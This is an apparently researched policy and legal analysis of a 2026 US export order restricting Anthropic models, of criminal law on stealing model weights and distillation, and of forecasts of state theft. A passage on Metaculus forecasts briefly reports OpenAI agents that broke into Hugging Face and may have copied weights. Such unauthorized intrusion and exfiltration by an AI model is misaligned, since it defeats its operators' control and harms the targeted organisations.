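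The order's worldwide reach is also hard to reconcile with section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about military intelligence users, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person "without precedent". The best defence of the order's breadth is that a Chinese officer can open an account through a front company in Canada, and a group linked to the Chinese state had already used Anthropic's coding agent through ordinary access in 2025. That defence doesn't explain why the order covered Anthropic's employees, whom the company could identify.

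The procedure drew objections too. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick 12 questions in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), including what criteria he had used, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Commerce had followed section 4817's public notice process. Kessler later confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require such a review.

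### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

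Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that one of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court appears to have ruled on the order's legality, so Commerce can use the same theory again, and the next company to receive such a letter would have to start the argument from the beginning.

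### Allies and economists

Many allied governments were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems when it became unavailable, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the same administration had loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic said the 26 June exemption covered American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, so it did not help the allies.

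France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis disagreed with those who saw the order as a weapon against Europe. He thought it might reflect a real security concern or a disproportionate response, but not a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at allies. American customers lost the models on the same night, which supports his view of the intent. But an ally loses access whatever the motive, so the concern about reliability remains.

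Critics of the order's economic effects argued that it would send customers to China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an analysis from the Peterson Institute for International Economics warning that ad hoc controls on American models could help Chinese ones. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, made a similar argument, noting that no country can suddenly ban the use of a model that people have already downloaded.

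Competitors used the order to promote their own models. The day after it was issued, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, and advertised its borderless access. Sakana, a Japanese company, promoted its model as free of the risk of export controls, Lawfare reports. Z.ai must have finished training GLM-5.2 before the order, so the release is evidence of quick marketing, not of lost American sales. It is unknown whether the 18-day interruption changed many customers' long-term plans.

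The ban most clearly harmed defenders. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that it was obstructing legitimate security work, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

### How the reasoning applies to a stolen copy

The government's fear would be much better founded if a foreign intelligence service had the weights. The service would not need a jailbreak, since Fable 5's classifiers don't come with the weights, and Anthropic could not cut off its access by closing an account.

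In a theft, Anthropic's main defence would also fail. Its argument that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws addressed only the marginal risk from one narrow bypass. A thief would get all of the model's capabilities, and in June 2026 no downloadable model was as good at hacking. The lawmakers' question about open-weight models would matter a great deal, because the answer would show how long the thief's advantage would last.

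Most of the legal objections would weaken as well. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, which is sceptical of the order, agrees that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. If the recipient were Chinese military intelligence, section 744.22 would describe the case exactly.

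After a theft, however, such an order would be nearly useless. Commerce could end all use of the models in June because Anthropic or its partners controlled every copy, and Anthropic obeyed. If a model were stolen, the same order would take it away from hospitals and software companies that were using it to find flaws in their own systems, while the thief could keep using the stolen copy.

The June settlement could help a little against theft, because an attempt to steal the weights would probably count as the malicious activity that Anthropic promised to report, although the published accounts of the letters do not mention theft. The original ban on foreign employees could also have helped a little by restricting access to the weights, at least for staff who worked with them directly, but Commerce dropped it after two weeks. Insiders are a serious risk, but nationality is a crude way to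 identify them, since a foreign service can bribe an American too. Rozenshtein also warned that such a ban could exclude the researchers needed to fix the problem and make it harder to recruit foreign talent.

### Why the letters set no threshold

Lutnick named two products, and the published passages contain no threshold for hacking ability, test scores or training compute. A developer who read all three letters therefore could not work out which future model would lead to a fourth letter.

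The government's actions don't point to an unstated rule either. If the test was whether a jailbroken model could find software flaws, OpenAI should have received a letter about GPT-5.5, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models in this way. If it was whether a model was among the world's best at hacking, Commerce had no reason to lift the order on 30 June, because Anthropic's commitments did not reduce what the weights could do.

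The best explanation is that Commerce wanted to be able to trust the developer's safeguards and its willingness to cooperate. That is a defensible basis for deciding who may use a model through its developer, but it is irrelevant to theft, because a thief can remove the safeguards and has not agreed to cooperate. By Commerce's reasoning, a stolen copy would have been as dangerous on 1 July as on 12 June. Yet none of the three published commitments specifically required Anthropic to protect the weights better.

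Politics makes it even harder to infer a rule from the order. Anthropic was already in court over a Pentagon blacklisting, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Officials may have had a genuine security concern and still acted faster because they disliked the company.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could turn the episode into a usable standard by publishing the technical features that make a model a concern, which would inform every developer at once. Commerce could do this through 0Y521, its holding category for items it wants to control before giving them a permanent classification. The classified benchmark that Trump ordered ten days before the first letter might supply those features, if the government were willing to disclose them.

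Commerce has not taken this route. Its next major rule on remote access took effect on 19 November and concerns chips and servers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The same rule removed ECCN 4E091, the Biden-era category for closed weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Commerce could still send another letter, because section 744.22 applies to any item under the export regulations, even one without its own category. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate before releasing a model.

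## Trade secret theft or national security offence

Commerce's letters controlled what Anthropic could do with its own models, but if someone steals a model, prosecutors have to decide which crime to charge. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 gives them two main choices. Section 1832 of the federal criminal code covers theft of trade secrets, and Section 1831 covers economic espionage, which officials treat as a national security crime.

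Both offences require a trade secret, meaning information that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect and that has economic value because others don't know it. The Act's examples include formulas, programs and codes in any form, so a model's weights almost certainly qualify unless they have been published.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
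| Conduct | Stealing, copying or passing on the secret, or knowingly receiving a stolen one | The same |
| Who the thief means to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or an organisation or person acting for one |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | Not required |
| Link to commerce | The secret must relate to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
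| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine for an individual, per count | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

The commerce requirement once left a gap that would have mattered for unreleased models. In 2012 an appeals court reversed the conviction of a programmer who had taken Goldman Sachs's trading code, because the bank used the code internally and never meant to sell it. That December, Congress extended section 1832 to secrets related to services as well as products, so it should now cover a model that a developer uses only to run its business.

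### The beneficiary decides

Sections 1831 and 1832 differ mainly in whom the thief meant to benefit. Neither requires prosecutors to prove that the stolen secret is dangerous or ahead of its rivals. The Justice Department's prosecution policy lists the type of secret among the factors to weigh, so a model's abilities could affect whether prosecutors bring a case, but they would not turn a section 1832 case into a section 1831 case.

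Economic espionage cases can involve ordinary commercial products. For about 15 years the Justice Department pursued one against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, over a method for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, Pangang spent years contesting whether prosecutors had properly served it with a summons, and the department dropped the case for good in July 2026.

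Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams, an executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, stole eight "zero-day exploits", which are ways into software through flaws that have no fix yet. They went to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer, according to the U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to two counts of ordinary trade secret theft.

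| Thief or defendant | What was at stake | Intended beneficiary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dongfan Chung, Boeing engineer | Space Shuttle and Delta IV rocket documents | The Chinese government | Economic espionage conviction; about 16 years in prison |
| Pangang Group | Method for making a white pigment | Pangang, owned by the Chinese state | Economic espionage charges, dropped in 2026 |
| Peter Williams, L3Harris executive | Eight unpatched software exploits | A Russian broker | Guilty plea to trade secret theft |
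| Linwei Ding, Google engineer | Designs for AI chips and data centres | His own start-up in China, and allegedly the Chinese state | Trade secret convictions stand; espionage convictions overturned |

Investigators found letters in Chung's house from Chinese intelligence telling him what to collect. Evidence like that makes a section 1831 case fairly simple. Prosecutors had no evidence that direct against Ding, whose case produced the first economic espionage conviction over AI.

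### What Linwei Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped graphics chips run AI work in its data centres. From 21 May 2022 until May 2023, he copied internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

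In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for training large models on clusters of chips. A document he sent to its staff that November said Google's platform was something "we just need to replicate and upgrade". He did not tell Google about either company.

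Google noticed a further upload on 2 December 2023, while Ding was in China. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier files. Camera footage later showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was abroad. Ding resigned on 26 December, after booking a one-way flight to Beijing, and the FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

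The indictment lists seven categories of stolen secrets, including the internal specifications of Google's own AI chip, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking any model's weights, although his job gave him access to confidential information about the models that Google's data centres ran.

His method also wouldn't have worked for stealing weights. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, which would come to 1.4 gigabytes at an assumed 100 kilobytes a page. A two-terabyte weight file would be about 1,400 times as large and couldn't pass through a notes application. The documents he took belong with the stolen methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, which help a company build models and run them more cheaply.

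According to the indictment, Google's precautions included badge readers, two-factor login, records of file transfers and limits on who could open sensitive documents. These precautions resemble RAND's SL1 and SL2. The "reasonable measures" the law requires are therefore much weaker than the security needed to stop a state, and a developer doesn't lose its legal rights by falling short of SL4.

### The verdict and its reversal

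Prosecutors charged Ding with one count of trade secret theft and one of economic espionage for each category of secret. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts, which carried a combined maximum of 175 years in prison. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's national security chief said in the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that Ding had put American technological leadership at risk.

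Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Ding's argument that section 1831 did not apply because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria ruled that the text required no such involvement, Courthouse News Service reported. The thief must intend to benefit a foreign government, but that government need not know of the thief.

The case failed on the timing of that intention. At trial, the government's theft charges rested on uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but its best evidence about China dated from later. In autumn 2023 Ding sought work with two entities that the Chinese government controls, then applied to a state-backed talent programme, saying he would help China reach an international level of computing power. In Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Chhabria says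 he finds it "very hard" to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October.

Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned from the start to make his company succeed by working with the state. They also pointed out that he had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when his interest in state partners was already clear. The judge answered that prosecutors had never told the jury the December download was itself a theft of trade secrets.

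On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the theft convictions. In his order, he found too little evidence that Ding "knew or intended" during the uploads that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (quoted in Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026).

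The judge overturned Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't connected the acts they charged to any wish to help the Chinese state, but let the theft convictions stand. The judge didn't find that Ding never had such a wish. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is right about the outcome, but its conclusion that the government "proved a theft and did not prove a state" makes the ruling sound broader than it was.

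On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Prosecutors had asked for 70 months in prison and the defence for three months of home confinement, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. The judge exceeded the recommended range of zero to six months because he thought it understated the seriousness of the crime, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

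The case isn't over. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

### What the ruling means for stolen weights

Suppose an engineer copies a model's weights in March, intending to start a company, and offers them to a foreign intelligence service in October. On Chhabria's reasoning, the March copying is ordinary theft. But if the engineer then hands over the weights, that transfer should count as economic espionage on its own, because section 1831 covers passing on a secret as well as taking it. The gap is therefore narrow and mostly protects a thief who is caught before delivering anything. Prosecutors can narrow it further by charging each later download or act of possession separately.

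A spy who already works for a foreign government at the time of the theft is easier to convict if the link can be proved in open court. That may be hard if the evidence comes from intercepted messages or a source inside the foreign intelligence service. Prosecutors might then settle for a section 1832 charge even when they are sure who ordered the theft.

The size of the loss may affect the thief's sentence more than the choice of statute. Under the federal sentencing guidelines in force in 2025, trade secret theft started at offence level 6, and a loss of more than $250 million added 28 levels. The resulting level of 34 meant 151 to 188 months for a first offender, longer than the ten-year maximum for a single theft count. Judges may count the cost of developing a stolen secret towards the loss. Ding's guideline range of zero to six months suggests that the court counted very little loss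 to Google.

Under the same guidelines, the theft of a closed model that cost $5.6 million to train would add 18 levels, for a range of 51 to 63 months. That sentence would be shorter than the one for stealing the $250 million model, even if the cheaper model were better at hacking and its theft therefore more dangerous. Defence lawyers would also argue that the developer still has its model, so it did not lose most of the training cost.

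### Sanctions without a conviction

Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of January 2023, the State Department can impose sanctions over significant theft of trade secrets if the theft poses a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* sets out this test. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) notes that the department first used the Act on 24 February 2026, against Operation Zero.

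The second use came on 19 October, two months after Ding's partial acquittal. The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme, along with three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing and said it was trying to have the sanctions lifted, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

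China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the US sanctions and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry also said that China's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

The sanctions did not contradict the judge's ruling, because the State Department didn't have to prove Ding's intent or convince a jury. This makes the Act better suited than section 1831 to a theft with clear consequences but an unclear sponsor. The Act is weak against a state that never planned to use the stolen model in trade with the United States, and against an intelligence service, which has no American bank account to freeze. The Act's reference to economic health also has the same problem as the general economic criterion, since it could cover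 a large theft from almost any industry.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Officials can also describe a case as a national security matter while charging a much less serious offence. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. Its recordings were encrypted. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at the company as an engineer since July 2025.

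Prosecutors say he used an internal tool to look up room bookings, and that someone used his wife's chatbot account to ask about building a hidden recorder. After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and it recorded him checking behind the television. Guards then found a second recorder in a bag containing his identity card. These are allegations, and he had not been tried when the reports appeared.

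The OpenAI engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, half the maximum for one count of trade secret theft. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had gained access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to Capital.ua's *ФБР заарештувало інженера OpenAI за підозрою у прослуховувані розмов керівництва компанії*.

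The attorney general nevertheless called the theft of AI technology a serious threat to national security, according to ynet's *סערה ב-OpenAI*, which also reported that it was unclear what Alfozan had planned to do with the recordings. FBI director Kash Patel described the case as a counterintelligence matter, according to 24tv.ua's *В офісі OpenAI знайшли пристрій для підслуховування розмов керівництва*. The published accounts do not name any foreign government or company that Alfozan was working for.

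This makes sense as a first charge because prosecutors need to show only that he used the device and meant to record private conversations. For section 1832 they would have to identify a trade secret and show that he meant to take it, and for section 1831 they would also need a foreign beneficiary. They can add charges if they find such a beneficiary. The only foreign element in the public evidence is his nationality, which does not satisfy section 1831.

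### Whether weights could be defence secrets

The Espionage Act of 1917 carries heavier penalties than the trade secret laws. Section 793 sets a maximum of ten years in prison for obtaining national defence information with intent or reason to believe that it will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Section 794 allows life imprisonment, and in limited circumstances death, for passing such information to a foreign government.

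The Act predates the modern classification system, and these sections don't require the information to be classified. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941) the Supreme Court held that "national defense" broadly covered the armed forces and related preparations, so prosecutors could argue that the weights of a model able to find a way into military networks concern the national defence, whoever trained it. Their argument would be stronger if the armed forces already used the model.

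The main obstacle to an espionage charge is that a private company made the weights and keeps them secret for its own reasons. Courts have usually required the government itself to hold the information closely. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), an appeals court reversed the espionage conviction of a man who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany before the United States entered the war. His sources were magazines, trade fairs and letters to manufacturers. The court saw no crime in passing on information that the armed services had not thought it necessary to withhold.

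The government has never ordered any developer to withhold its weights, so a thief's lawyers would rely on *Heine*. Prosecutors would reply that anyone diligent could have gathered Heine's material, while weights are protected by locks and passwords. This is a good reply, but the company rather than the government set up those protections, and nobody seems to have tested the argument in court. Harold Edgar and Benno Schmidt, law professors who published the best-known study of these statutes in 1973, described the state of the rules on defence secrets as "benign indeterminacy".

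Fair warning is another difficulty. A defendant would need reason to believe that the information could hurt the country or help another one. That would be easy to show for someone who sold Astra's weights to a foreign army, but harder for an employee who took a model whose hacking ability the government had rated in secret.

Classification would remove much of the doubt, but the government can't simply classify a company's model. Under Executive Order 13526, which has governed classification since 2009, the information must be owned by, produced by or for, or under the control of the government. A model that a company trains at its own expense for paying customers doesn't meet that condition. If a company trained a version on classified documents for an agency, the government could classify that version, but the commercial model it came from, which a thief would probably target, would remain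 unclassified.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on the design of atomic weapons is "restricted" from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without government help. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Higher courts never ruled on whether the approach was constitutional.

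Congress could write a similar rule for weights above a capability threshold. None of the theft laws has such a threshold. But frontier models have far more civilian uses than nuclear weapon designs, and a single model answers questions for millions of people. Every engineer with access to restricted weights would need a security clearance, which would exclude many foreign staff, as Commerce's June order briefly did. The rule would also need a way to lift the restriction on a model once an equally capable one was free to download.

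### Laws that name a technology or a foreign power

Britain's National Security Act 2023 links trade secrets to foreign powers in much the same way as section 1831, but it requires less knowledge on the thief's part. Under section 2, a person who obtains, copies, keeps or discloses a trade secret without authority commits an offence if the conduct is for a foreign power. It is enough that the person ought reasonably to have known that they lacked authority and were acting for a foreign power. The offence also covers a person who intends to benefit a foreign power, and prosecutors don't have to identify which power. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

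The Ding prosecution might have gone better under this law. The foreign link can come from a wider "course of conduct" that includes the theft, and retaining a trade secret is itself an offence. His plans in autumn 2023 would therefore have counted against him while he still had the files. But a British jury would have needed to find that he was acting for the Chinese state or meant to benefit it.

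Section 1 of the British Act may matter more for weights. It covers "protected information", which includes information that one would reasonably expect to be restricted to protect the country's safety or interests, whether or not it belongs to the government. A model that could help make a biological weapon might well qualify for that reason, though no court appears to have considered the question. Prosecutors would also have to prove a foreign link and a purpose that the thief knew, or should have known, would harm the country. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

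Taiwan and South Korea publish lists of technologies whose theft they punish more severely. Taiwan's National Security Act, as amended in 2022, protects the trade secrets of "national core key technologies". Stealing one for a foreign state, China or an organisation they control carries five to 12 years in prison. Stealing one for use abroad carries three to ten years, and prosecutors do not need to prove that a government was behind it. Prosecutors first used these provisions in August 2025, in a case over the chipmaker TSMC's two-nanometre process. The main defendant had left TSMC for the Taiwanese arm of a Japanese equipment maker.

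In South Korea, anyone who illegally takes a "national core technology" abroad faces at least three years in prison, along with a fine. The official list has more than 70 entries, mostly in manufacturing fields such as chips, displays, batteries and ships.

| Law | What makes the theft more than a commercial crime | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| United States, section 1831 | Intended or known benefit to a foreign government | 15 years |
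| Britain, section 2 | Conduct for a foreign power, or meant to benefit one | 14 years |
| Britain, section 1 | Foreign link, protected information and a harmful purpose | Life |
| Taiwan | Listed technology, plus a foreign principal or intended use abroad | 12 years |
| South Korea | Listed technology leaving the country | No set maximum; at least 3 years |

Neither list appears to include the weights of a general-purpose AI model. Taiwan's first list, from December 2023, covered defence, space, agriculture, chips and information security. South Korea names AI as one of its "national strategic technologies", but under a separate policy that mainly directs research and investment. Both countries wrote their theft laws to protect industries in which their companies lead the world, and neither leads in frontier models.

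A list gives companies and employees clear notice of what the state considers important, which American law does not do for AI. But a list of AI models would be hard to keep up to date. A chip process can stay ahead for years, while an entry naming Mythos Preview would have been out of date within about five months if GLM-5.3 really matched it. An entry covering any closed model clearly better than the best downloadable one would last longer, but someone would have to decide which models qualified at the time of each theft. Taiwan's use of both a list and a foreign link seems the most sensible basis for a law on weights, because the model's importance and the thief's purpose both affect how much harm a theft does.

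### Whether distillation is theft

Distillation fits these laws much less well than copying a file does. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, spreading the activity over many services to avoid detection. Kelley (2026) reports in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* that the agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted".

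A developer's simplest legal claim is for breach of contract, because the leading developers' terms of service forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. The damages might be small. If a company extracted ten billion tokens at an assumed price of $20 per million, it paid the developer $200,000 for them. The developer lost no sales on those tokens, and its real loss, a stronger competitor, is hard to value in dollars.

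Trade secret law is harder to apply to distillation because the developer gives the model's answers to customers. The Economic Espionage Act also excludes reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it, from its definition of "improper means", and distillation looks a lot like reverse engineering.

There are two reasonable counterarguments. The first is that misrepresentation counts as improper means, and a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names is misrepresenting itself. The second comes from *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a civil case in which an appeals court held that copying millions of insurance quotes from a public website could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A prosecutor could make the same argument about copying millions of a model's answers. But a student model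 only approximates its teacher, and a court might decide that the developer's secret, the weights, never left the developer's servers.

Even if distillation were theft, the advisory's finding that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns would not make it economic espionage. Under section 1831, prosecutors would have to prove that the company's staff knew or intended that the government would benefit. According to Chhabria's early ruling, a government need not know about the theft at all. After his August ruling, prosecutors would also want evidence of that intention from the time of the extraction.

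The agencies recommended no prosecutions. They advised developers to look for unusual patterns of use, share intelligence with one another and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. The measures are meant to make distillation less profitable. The government probably can't bring the companies doing it to court while they and their staff are in China.

As of early December, Congress does not appear to have made distillation or the theft of model weights a separate crime. The remote-access bill that the House passed in January would extend export controls, and Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits, but neither would change which offence a thief has committed.

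## Forecasts of when states will target frontier weights

Developers and governments have to decide how much to spend on security before a theft happens, and that depends partly on when a state is likely to try. Several people have published dates or probabilities, but these are hard to compare because they concern different events. An intelligence service could make frontier weights one of its top priorities, which outsiders would rarely learn about. It could succeed in copying a model, or a government, company or newspaper could publicly confirm a theft.

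If the leading laboratories are at or just below SL3, as the Financial Times reported, a standard state operation (OC4 on RAND's scale) might be enough to steal a model. A state could therefore do so without first making weights a top priority, and the public might never hear of it.

### The dated forecasts

In Situational Awareness, published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He meant research methods, which he thought needed protection years before weights did. He gave no date for the theft of weights, but he tied the danger to AGI, which he considered a real possibility in three or four years. He expected AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency. He thought China's leaders had probably not yet grasped AGI's importance and so were not yet making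 the most extreme efforts.

The 24-month period in Aschenbrenner's forecast ended in June 2026. Linwei Ding took documents from Google before the forecast was made, and no comparable leak during the period seems to have become public. That doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because an engineer can pass on a method in conversation without the leak becoming public.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but China is only about half a year behind, a smaller gap than its chip shortage alone would predict. Leaked methods could explain the difference, but so could distillation, published research and good Chinese engineering. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits DeepSeek with genuine advances in model design. It disputes Aschenbrenner's premise that protecting weights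 and methods would give a country a lasting advantage, because capable AI has spread anyway.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, contains the most specific forecast of weight theft. Dean expected China to steal the most advanced American model in early 2027, but gave no probability. He adapted RAND's security levels so that a developer reaches a level only if it has a 95% chance of defeating the attackers that level is meant to stop when they try to steal the weights in under two months. He put the leading American company at about level 3 in December 2026 and did not expect it to reach level 5 for another year, even with a top-priority government effort. He also expected AI to make American AI research twice as fast by December 2026 and five times as fast by April 2027, so the weights would become much more valuable before the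 company could secure them.

Some of Dean's intermediate estimates have come due:

- **Security:** If the Financial Times is right, the companies are roughly where he expected, or slightly below.
- **China's lag:** He expected about six months, which is close to most estimates for 2026.
- **Hacking ability:** By December 2026 he expected AI to complete half of the tasks that take five top professionals five hours, or 25 hours of work in all. In July the strongest closed models took over the British institute's 20-hour network in six or seven of ten attempts. That was a single network with no defenders, but it suggests that hacking ability arrived at least on schedule.
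- **A national project:** He expected Chinese companies to start merging into one state effort around mid-2026. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek were still releasing rival models that autumn.

The last miss matters for theft, because a single state project would be the obvious user of a stolen American model.

Dean also reports a poll from an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Of 27 respondents, 21 (78%) agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. The 78% is the share of respondents who thought a theft more likely than not, not the probability of a theft. People who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than other experts do. Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey in 2026.

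Forecasting platforms give probabilities, but mostly for whether a theft will be publicly confirmed. On 9 May 2026, traders on Manifold, where people bet with play money, put the chance at 41% in *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…*. The market resolves to yes only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack before 2027 and says it believes the attackers stole the weights of a proprietary model. A government announcement would not be enough on its own, and a theft by an employee with authorised access might not count as a cyberattack. No such disclosure seems to have appeared by early December.

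The market's 41% was probably too high. It resolves yes only if a theft happens, someone notices it and the company admits it. If companies noticed and announced half of all thefts, a 41% chance of an announcement would imply an 82% chance of a theft within eight months. One account that bet against the market made a similar argument and estimated 25%, then 18%. On the same assumption, 18% would imply a 36% chance of a theft.

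Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* has a much more careful rule. A sophisticated Russian group must steal the weights of a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and an authoritative source, such as a Western intelligence agency, must name Russia before 2030. The group must have removed the weights but does not have to have used them. The price was 50%, but only three people had traded, so it is almost worthless as a forecast.

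The other main platform, Metaculus, collects probabilities instead of bets. *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…* covers leaks as well as thefts before 2030, and only six people had answered it. Fourteen people answered *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*, about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. In September they gave a 7% chance of confirmation that the agents had copied OpenAI weights, which would be a theft by an AI system, not a state.

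In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 people put a 1% chance on Meta's OPT-175B model being leaked or hacked before 2023, and neither happened. A different Meta model leaked in 2023, so the correct forecast about OPT-175B was a poor guide to the company's security.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
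|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, June 2024 | Key research methods leak to China | None given | June 2026 | Deadline passed; no public evidence either way |
| Dean, April 2025 | China steals the best American model | None given | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Workshop poll in Dean, November 2024 | A state steals frontier weights from an American company | 21 of 27 people thought it more likely than not | Before 2030 | Not yet due |
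| Manifold, May 2026 | One of four companies announces a theft | 41% | Before 2027 | No known announcement |
| Manifold, December 2025 | An authoritative source blames Russia for a theft | 50%, from three traders | Before 2030 | Not yet due |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | Confirmation that OpenAI's agents took weights | 7% | Before 2027 | No known confirmation |
| Metaculus, 2022 | Leak or hack of Meta's OPT-175B | 1% | Before 2023 | Did not happen |

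### From capability to priority

An intelligence service has many possible targets, so a model's ability alone doesn't make its weights a priority. The service has to weigh the model's value, the cost of the operation, how soon the model will be out of date, and what the service could build or buy instead.

*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk published on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the F-35 fighter as its precedent. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property, and China stole many of the plans and used them in its own fighter. Weapons designs usually keep their value for a long time, perhaps decades for a fighter, so a theft that takes years can still be worthwhile. A model, however, can lose most of its advantage before an operation to steal it is finished.

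Let V be what the model's advantage is worth to the service per month when the model is new, and let L be its shelf life, the number of months until the service could get an equally good model without stealing one. If the operation takes D months and the advantage shrinks steadily to nothing, then:

Value of the theft = ½ × V × (L − D)² ÷ L

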